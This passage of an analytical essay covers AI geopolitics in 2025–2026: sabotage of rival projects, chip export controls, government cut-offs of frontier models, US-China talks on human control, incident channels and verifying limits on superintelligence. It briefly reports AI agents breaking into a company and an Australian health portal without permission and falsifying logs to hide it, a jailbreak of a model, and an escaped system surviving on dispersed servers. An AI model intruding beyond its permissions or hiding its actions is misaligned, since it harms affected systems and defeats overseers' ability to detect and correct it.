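Interference can also reduce safety without altering the model. Engineers repairing damage and hunting for spies have less time for testing. The project may become more secretive, so fewer outsiders can check its work. A government that has lost six months may try to make up the time by skipping precautions. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, Saddam Hussein put far more effort into a secret nuclear programme, and some historians think the attack did more to encourage him than to stop him.

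How sabotage affects the state that carries it out depends on that state's enmity toward its rival. Suppose again that the state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5 and that sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Left alone, the rival has an 80% chance of keeping control. The last column shows the results if failed sabotage cuts that chance to 40%. All the figures are invented and leave out the risk of war.

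| Enmity | Do nothing | Sabotage, rival stays careful | Sabotage, rival becomes careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

At an enmity of 0.5, sabotage is slightly better than doing nothing if the rival stays careful, and worse if it does not. At 0.8, sabotage is better in both cases, because the state already expected to lose most of what it valued. The states most likely to sabotage a project are therefore also the least likely to be deterred by the risk of making it more dangerous. Other countries would share that danger, including some with no quarrel with either side.

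The method of sabotage also affects the risk of losing control of AI. Disabling a rival's chips reduces the computing power it has to train or run a dangerous system, but if its model is secretly altered, the rival may have as much computing power as before and be less able to predict what the model will do. A state that feared loss of control would therefore have good reason not to tamper with a model's behaviour or interfere with the rival's safety research.

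Delaney says supporters of MAIM might want companies to stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can still see what they are doing and sabotage their projects with cyberattacks. But thieves could exploit the same weaknesses to steal a model and run it without safeguards.

Protecting AI projects from sabotage could make them harder to shut down. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure and building in spare capacity so that it can survive an attack. If a system at one of those sites escaped control, the spare capacity might help it keep running, and the government would have to find and shut down more sites.

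## How do states compete by denying one another chips and models?

The United States limits which AI chips China can buy, and for 18 days in June 2026 it barred all foreigners, including allies, from two of the most capable American models. Denying technology to a rival is less likely to start a war than sabotaging its projects, and governments do it openly. These restrictions also give other states a reason to seek chips and models that no foreign government can cut off, even if they are less capable or have weaker safeguards.

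### From the 2022 ban to licensed sales

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 to hold back Chinese AI and military technology. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading chips, then made weaker ones that it could still sell there, including the H20. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to more of the equipment, software and memory that China needs to make its own advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024).

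The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China several times. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but not Nvidia's best chip. Under a rule of 15 January 2026, officials consider each application to sell H200s individually instead of presuming they will refuse it.

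Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Shipments to China cannot exceed half the quantity that American customers receive for use in the United States, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips first. The US government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China.

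Few H200s reached China at first. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been "very few shipments", the South China Morning Post reported. He did not give a number.

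Sales then grew, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, and that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. These unofficial counts are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figure. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 cannot have been part of that quarter's sales.

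On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It did not explain why or say whether it would start again.

### The rules since November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may still be able to rent them in another country. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit is about the computing power of 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

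The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts using them to serve a restricted customer, its owner may need American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, according to Holland &amp; Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

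The rule may be open to a legal challenge. The export control bureau used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and it supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, suggests that the bureau is now claiming that authority without the new law.

The January policy on H200 sales appears to remain in place, but it has little effect while Nvidia is not shipping. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures against the November rule without saying what they will be.

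### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Chinese developers' complaints about a shortage of computing power are the best evidence that the controls work. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top AI laboratories had been vocal about the shortage, and that some had said they might never catch up with their American competitors.

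China also makes far fewer advanced chips than it could buy. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could produce about 200,000 that year, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). If Reuters is right, the stockpile of H200s in Hong Kong was three times as large. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). FDD, a think tank whose China programme he chairs, takes an even stricter view in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

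Smuggling is further evidence that China needs American chips, but it also weakens the controls. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that prosecutors had charged three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. His investigators had more leads than they could follow, so he asked for 669 enforcement positions, up from 299.

It is hard to tell how much of the American lead comes from the controls. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese companies are also short of money. OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion at the time, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. Asia Society estimates that the lead may be as short as two to three months. It might have been even shorter without the controls.

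Critics argue that the controls help China's chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up work on their own AI chips after 2022, and that Huawei's, though slower than Nvidia's, have become good enough for many uses. Nvidia lost its entire share of the Chinese market. Some American officials concluded that selling China the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow its progress towards independence.

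The events of 2026 do not support that plan. When the United States offered H200s, China largely refused them, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government was financially supporting Huawei and other local chipmakers, and had considered requiring companies to show that they were buying Chinese chips before they could import American ones. If China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States does, selling it more chips would do little to prevent that.

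However, the controls may be one reason Beijing is so determined to do without foreign chips. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but it had less reason to turn away good foreign chips when it could count on buying more. Relaxing the controls now may not restore that confidence, especially after so many policy changes.

The controls could slow China for several years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. A government might accept that result if it expected superintelligence soon, but regret it if it expected decades of ordinary competition.

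### Who controls a chip after it is sold?

Smuggled chips work as well as licensed ones, so some American politicians want chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips subject to export controls. Two months later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that no other chip can produce. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. All of mainland China is farther away than that, so the chip cannot be there. The owner cannot make the chip seem closer than it is, because tampering can only delay the reply.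 A smuggler could still disconnect the chip, and officials would then know that it was missing but not where it had gone.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors (hidden ways to get into a device or control it) in its H20 chip. The regulator mentioned American proposals to track chips, and claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. A few days later it added that they had no "kill switches" either, and that building one would create a weakness hackers could exploit.

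The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that there was one, but outsiders cannot easily inspect every part of a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The bill in Congress concerned features that the government might require in future, so it was not evidence about the H20. By December 2025, according to Reuters, Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location, but customers could choose whether to install it.

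A location check does not let anyone switch a chip off, but the Chinese worry is understandable. If a chip has to contact an American server regularly, a later update could make it stop working without that server's permission. The H200 deal added to the suspicion because the chips had to pass through American territory for the US government to collect its 25%. Chinese officials reportedly feared this would introduce hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

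American officials have similar fears about Chinese products. A US rule bans Chinese software from new passenger cars starting with the 2027 model year, and Kessler defends it as protection against sabotage and data theft. Either government can reject a product without proof of a back door if it thinks the other could order a company to add one.

### Who could use the best models in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company thought the model was too dangerous to release publicly, so it gave access only to selected partners, who could use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Most of the early partners were American.

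| Who wanted access | What happened |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The government was running its own tests by April |
| European Union | EU authorities had almost no access until early June, when Anthropic agreed to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Other friendly countries | In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries |
| China | Anthropic refused a request from a Chinese think tank |

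The June expansion included India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, France and Germany, according to a Financial Times list that Business Today (2026) reproduced. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access only after weeks of pressure from finance ministers and the European Central Bank, The Next Web reported. Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks relied on, but the banks' regulators could not use the model.

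The Chinese request to Anthropic for an AI model came at a private meeting in Singapore. American officials told the New York Times they believed Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*. The Chinese government has other ways to learn about American models. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying the abilities of leading American systems on an industrial scale by training their own models on those systems' answers, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this.

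Anthropic also introduced two newer models in early June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a public model with stronger safeguards. On 12 June, days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using either model, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

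Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen this jailbreak expose only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear legal process for doing so.

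The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks ensuring its "alignment" with American interests. He was using the word to describe a government's power over a company rather than the goals of its model.

In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the American government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

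### How allies responded

The European Commission said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and that the order showed why Europe needed more of its own technology. The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that such cut-offs were becoming normal. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, suggested persuading Anthropic to move to Europe. The Decoder called this unrealistic in *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*.

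European researchers disagreed about what to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin says Europe must build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models such as Mythos, and would secure access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by the threat of trade measures. A contract might not help if a government ordered the supplier to break it, so much would depend on whether the trade threat was credible.

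Singapore's digital ministry told parliament in July that the most advanced models are useful for research and cybersecurity, but that these uses are a small part of the demand for AI (MDDI, 2026). It said capable models are already available for most other purposes. The ministry plans to keep working with several suppliers so that it does not depend on one.

Many European businesses also kept buying American AI. Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most of them put productivity and performance ahead of independence. A company may reasonably accept a small risk of losing a service for a few weeks, but a government has to consider what would happen if every hospital and power company lost it at once.

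### What an open-weight model offers

A state that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, train it further and keep its data at home. The developer cannot turn that copy off, even if a foreign government orders it to. This makes Chinese open-weight models attractive even to countries that distrust China. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the most capable Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 can.

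A developer cannot recall an open-weight model. When officials warned about Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off, add safeguards and bring it back. If the model had been open-weight, every existing copy would have kept working with the same flaw, and users could have removed the safeguards. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to watch for misuse, which it could not do if they ran the model themselves.

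The state does not become fully independent either. It still needs chips to run the model, and a Singaporean company might need an American licence to get the best ones. It also depends on a foreign developer to publish the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the June order that nobody should count on companies continuing to publish new versions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. That delay could matter a great deal to anyone defending a power grid against hackers who have a newer model, though it hardly matters to an office that wants help with translation. The gap may be longer for particular skills. Anthropic expected in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them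 without safeguards against misuse.

### A middle-sized state's choice

Suppose a middle-sized state wants AI to help protect its public services. The best model runs on a foreign company's computers and is worth 100 a year to the state (these figures are invented). In a year when the foreign government cuts off access, the model is worth only 20, because services suffer while the state finds a replacement. An open-weight model that the state runs itself is worth 80 a year, after allowing for its weaker performance and for accidents and misuse that a hosting company might have prevented.

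If the chance of a cut-off in any year is *p*, the hosted model is worth:

100(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 100 − 80*p*

The state should therefore prefer its own model if *p* is above 25%. It could also use the hosted model and keep the open-weight one ready as a backup. If the backup costs 6 a year and raises the value of a year in which the state is cut off from 20 to 75, before subtracting that cost, the combination is worth 94 − 25*p*.

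| Chance of a cut-off | Hosted model | Its own model | Hosted model with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96 | 80 | 92.75 |
| 20% | 84 | 80 | 89 |
| 60% | 52 | 80 | 79 |

The backup is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off is above about 11%, but relying on the state's own model alone is best only when that chance is above 56%. This may be why a plan like Singapore's, which uses several suppliers, appeals to governments that think a cut-off is possible but not likely.

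A cut-off is most likely during a serious dispute, which may be when the state needs the model most. If a cut-off year were worth −100 instead of 20, the state should prefer its own model to the hosted one without a backup whenever *p* was above 10%. Two allies could agree on the chance of a cut-off and still choose differently because one has a hostile neighbour and would be harmed more by losing the model.

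### Is this a preference for less control?

A state that chooses an open-weight model would rather have a system that nobody can recall than a better-protected one that another government can switch off. This is a mild form of preferring uncontrolled AI to AI controlled by a rival, and it is much easier to observe because it shows in what governments buy and install.

A state that chooses to run its own copy of a model instead of using a hosted one still expects to direct that copy, and can turn off its own servers if the model misbehaves. It may even have more control than before, since it could not inspect or retrain the hosted model. It does without the developer's power over all the copies, including those that criminals use, but this is far from preferring loss of control.

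The stakes are also much lower. In the example, the state gives up 20 points of value a year to avoid a larger loss, and it can change its mind the following year. It may feel little hostility towards the country that supplies the hosted model. A French ministry can worry about losing access to Claude without thinking that American control of superintelligence would be as bad as a disaster.

The difference will shrink if open-weight models become able to break into companies, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If OpenAI had already published the weights behind those agents, it could have stopped only its own copies, and any state that relied on the model would have had good reason to keep its copy running.

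## What have rival states agreed about keeping humans in control?

The United States and China have agreed publicly that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. American officials say the two countries reached a wider understanding on military decisions in November 2026, but neither government put it in writing after the talks. Neither country has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

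### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and raised the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese delegates treated this as an academic worry and soon turned to American export controls.

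Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. He also said they tended to see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Either could explain what happened in Geneva. A Chinese delegate might add that China had an obvious reason to bring up chips, because it was cut off from the best ones.

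In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes detecting an attack, assessing it, choosing targets and passing on orders. AI could do most of that work while a person made the final decision. A president with six minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system would still be in control as the statement defines it.

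The statement changed little for the United States, which had already promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in nuclear decisions. Neither side offered a way to check the other's compliance. Sullivan valued it mainly because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

### The return to talks in 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. The administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing led officials to discuss an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May.

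After Trump's visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House made no formal announcement at first, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more or less confirmed the agreement in public remarks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue between the countries under Trump.

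Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks mainly about trade. China's state news agency covered AI in one sentence at the end of its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026). According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

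Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. In substance, the two governments listed the same plans: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another meeting in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents, though neither defined what counts as an incident.

The United States and China differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not mention super intelligence. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the two sides are discussing AI far more capable than people. If they wanted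 to limit such AI, they would first need a separate word for it.

The two sides also described the problem differently. Xi said at the White House that China and the United States should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. This could be an appeal for safety cooperation or a complaint about chip controls. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

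### Did the November dialogue take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no good public evidence that the new AI dialogue held a separate session there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue during the trip. He expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor the reports of Bessent's and Trump's remarks afterwards mention a session, and no document from one has appeared.

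According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not mention military decisions. The United States had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the summit in an article carried by The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

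The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Bessent was with Trump at the start of the meeting, so he is a better source than an official who stayed in Washington, but he was also presenting the trip as a success. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

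According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent first described the agreement as meaning that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. The first version would require a person to take part when a drone chose a target, while the second would let a general order an offensive and leave the choice of every target to machines.

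The second version would also fit better with American domestic policy. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic for insisting on a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which suggests that the government did not want a person behind every lethal decision.

On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a notable change, because Trump had argued that regulation would help China win.

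| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet again by November | "AI" dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet again in November |
| Incidents (September) | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, according to Xi |
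| Limits on AI (November) | "Joint guardrails", according to Trump | None mentioned |

Even a written version of the military agreement would be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look just like one that doesn't, and an army could convert one into the other with a software update. The person might also approve whatever the machine suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

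### What an incident channel needs

A government cannot warn its rival about an incident it has not heard about. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would have been no use for the first four days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, because even OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would therefore first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires developers to report most critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But those reports go to a state office, and 15 days is a long time in an international crisis. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure as little as one hour to report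 a serious cybersecurity incident. But these rules are mainly meant for victims of attacks, and a developer may not realise that its own agent has attacked someone.

The two governments must also agree on what is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, but it would leave out an agent that had entered a hospital's network and not yet damaged anything, which is when a warning would help most.

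Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should learn quickly of either kind of incident if it affects nuclear command systems. The affected country may not know which kind it is facing, and the main purpose of the communication channel between the leaders is to help it find out.

Suppose, with invented figures, that agents from a rival country have broken into a state's power grid. The state thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival government ordered it and a 40% chance that it was an accident. If it was an accident, the rival would send a warning nine times out of ten. If it was an attack, the rival would send a false warning three times out of ten. When a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to:

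(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 33%

If no warning arrives, the chance of an attack rises to about 91%. A channel can therefore make silence more alarming than it would be without one. Inferring an attack from silence would be a dangerous mistake if the rival government was silent only because the company had not told it, which is another reason to start with domestic reporting.

A warning is also more convincing if it comes with evidence, such as records of what the agents did. But those records might reveal how a secret model works or which flaws it found in the other country's software. Triolo thinks a channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree in advance on a short list of facts to share, such as when the incident began, which systems it reached and whether anyone has stopped it. Even records shared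 in good faith might mislead. Reuters reported that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. This is a good precedent for reporting accidents to a rival. It was clear what the agreement covered, because both sides knew what a nuclear weapon was and their armed forces owned all of them. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to define, because private companies own most advanced AI and an incident may look like ordinary hacking for weeks.

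A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo suggests that technical staff run the AI channel, perhaps from existing safety institutes. They might keep talking when ministers would not, and they would be better at telling a malfunction from an attack. In September the American and Chinese militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which could help if an incident involved weapons.

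### One country's failure, another's breach

VOA reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian government could secure the portal better and complain to Washington, but only OpenAI could correct the model, and only the United States had direct authority over OpenAI.

Investigators would normally suspect criminals or foreign spies after an unexplained intrusion into a health service. If the developer takes weeks to tell the victim the truth, officials may spend that time looking for the wrong culprit and miss the chance to limit the damage. Australia is a close American ally and was unlikely to mistake the breach for an act of war, but a similar breach of a Chinese military hospital could be much more dangerous.

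A channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out Australia. An American agent could harm people in a third country without anyone being notified. Governments could fix this fairly easily by requiring developers to notify any country whose systems their agents had entered, through the computer emergency teams that many countries already have.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially harmful arms. An expert group had until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The talks had not led to a ban by early November 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres said such weapons were politically unacceptable and states must prohibit them, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major*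 (2026).

The group works by consensus, so one government can block a result that nearly all the others want. In November 2025, 156 countries in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. Five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, while the United States has preferred voluntary principles to new binding rules.

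China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle but defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper it listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it kills indiscriminately. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and a ban based on this definition would still permit weapons that choose their own targets, as long as someone can switch them off.

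Many other governments want rules on how much say a person must have over each attack. Such rules would restrict weapons that armies want to use, so they are much harder to agree on. China's definition and Bessent's phrase "major military actions" avoid this difficulty by covering only what a careful general would reject anyway.

### How could anyone check a limit on superintelligence?

A treaty limiting superintelligence would need rules that inspectors could apply before such a system existed, because afterwards might be too late. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying.

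Computing power is the easiest to limit, since training an advanced model takes many specialised chips. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^27 operations, ten times the level at which California's Senate Bill 53 starts to apply. An H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second but might manage 40% of that in practice. A run at the limit would then take 100,000 chips about 290 days. It would use so much electricity and give off so much heat that it would be hard to hide from satellites.

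Hiding it would become easier with time. If better methods halved the computing power needed each year, after three years 12,500 chips could do what 100,000 do now in the same time. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover more and more ordinary data centres. They would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors can check only the ones they know about.

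Counting chips does not show what they are doing. A data centre that serves millions of customers and one that trains a forbidden model may contain the same equipment. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to tell them apart:

- Chips occasionally record a short code, or fingerprint, of the model weights they are holding.
- The developer keeps records of its training runs, including the data and intermediate versions of each model.
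- Inspectors take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which run produced them.
- They repeat small parts of that run to check that the records are genuine.

Random sampling makes this fairly practical. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. Sampling would not find an undeclared data centre. Governments would need satellites, intelligence agencies, records of electricity use and whistleblowers to do that.

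How much checking a treaty needs depends partly on how controllable states think superintelligence is. Suppose a state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, a superintelligence under its own control at 1 and a disaster at 0. If it cheats and inspectors catch it, a race begins, which is worth 0.3. All these figures are invented. If the chance of getting caught is *d* and the state's chance of keeping control is *k*, cheating is worth:

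(1 − *d*)*k* + 0.3*d*

| State's chance of keeping control | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 90% | 67% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 50% | None |

A government that thinks it has no better than an even chance of controlling a superintelligence has nothing to gain by cheating on a treaty, even without inspectors. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control will be deterred only if it expects that inspectors would probably catch it. Evidence that superintelligence is hard to control could therefore make a treaty easier to verify, while a breakthrough in alignment could make it harder. This reasoning leaves out the fear that the other side is cheating, which could lead even a state that doubts it can keep control to break the treaty.

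### Why inspection is hard to accept

To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the model's weights, its training data and the developer's code. These are what states and companies try hardest to keep from rivals. An inspector who copied them could save another country years of work. A rival could use even a list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why the problem of inspection prevents so many arms control agreements. A state can cheat if inspectors see too little, but inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn enough to help their own side win a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection avoids both dangers, and for many weapons no such level exists.

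States have good reason to worry about spying. Stalin feared foreign inspectors when he rejected the Baruch Plan in the 1940s, and in early 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather information. A Chinese official could cite either case if an American proposed to inspect a data centre in Shenzhen. An American official could point to White House accusations that Chinese companies copy American models.

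Engineers have tried to solve a similar problem for nuclear warheads. They designed instruments that measure a warhead behind a barrier and show inspectors only a green or red light, so that they do not learn the design. For AI, the United States and China could build a sealed computer centre that repeats parts of a training run and reports only whether the results match the records. Both sides would have to trust the machine. China, which has accused Nvidia of putting back doors in its chips, is unlikely to trust a sealed American computer, and Chinese chips would worry the Americans just as much. The states might have to build two machines and accept a result only when both machines produced it.

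A limit on the number of chips in one place would need much less intrusive inspection than a rule about how developers train their models. It would also restrict many harmless projects. States that refused to reveal their secrets could still accept a limit, but they would give up more useful AI than they would under a training rule.

### A trap, a delay or a shared danger?

American and Chinese officials each suspect the other side of wanting talks for its own advantage. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared losing its lead, and expected it to tighten its controls whatever happened. Washington did so with a new rule on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

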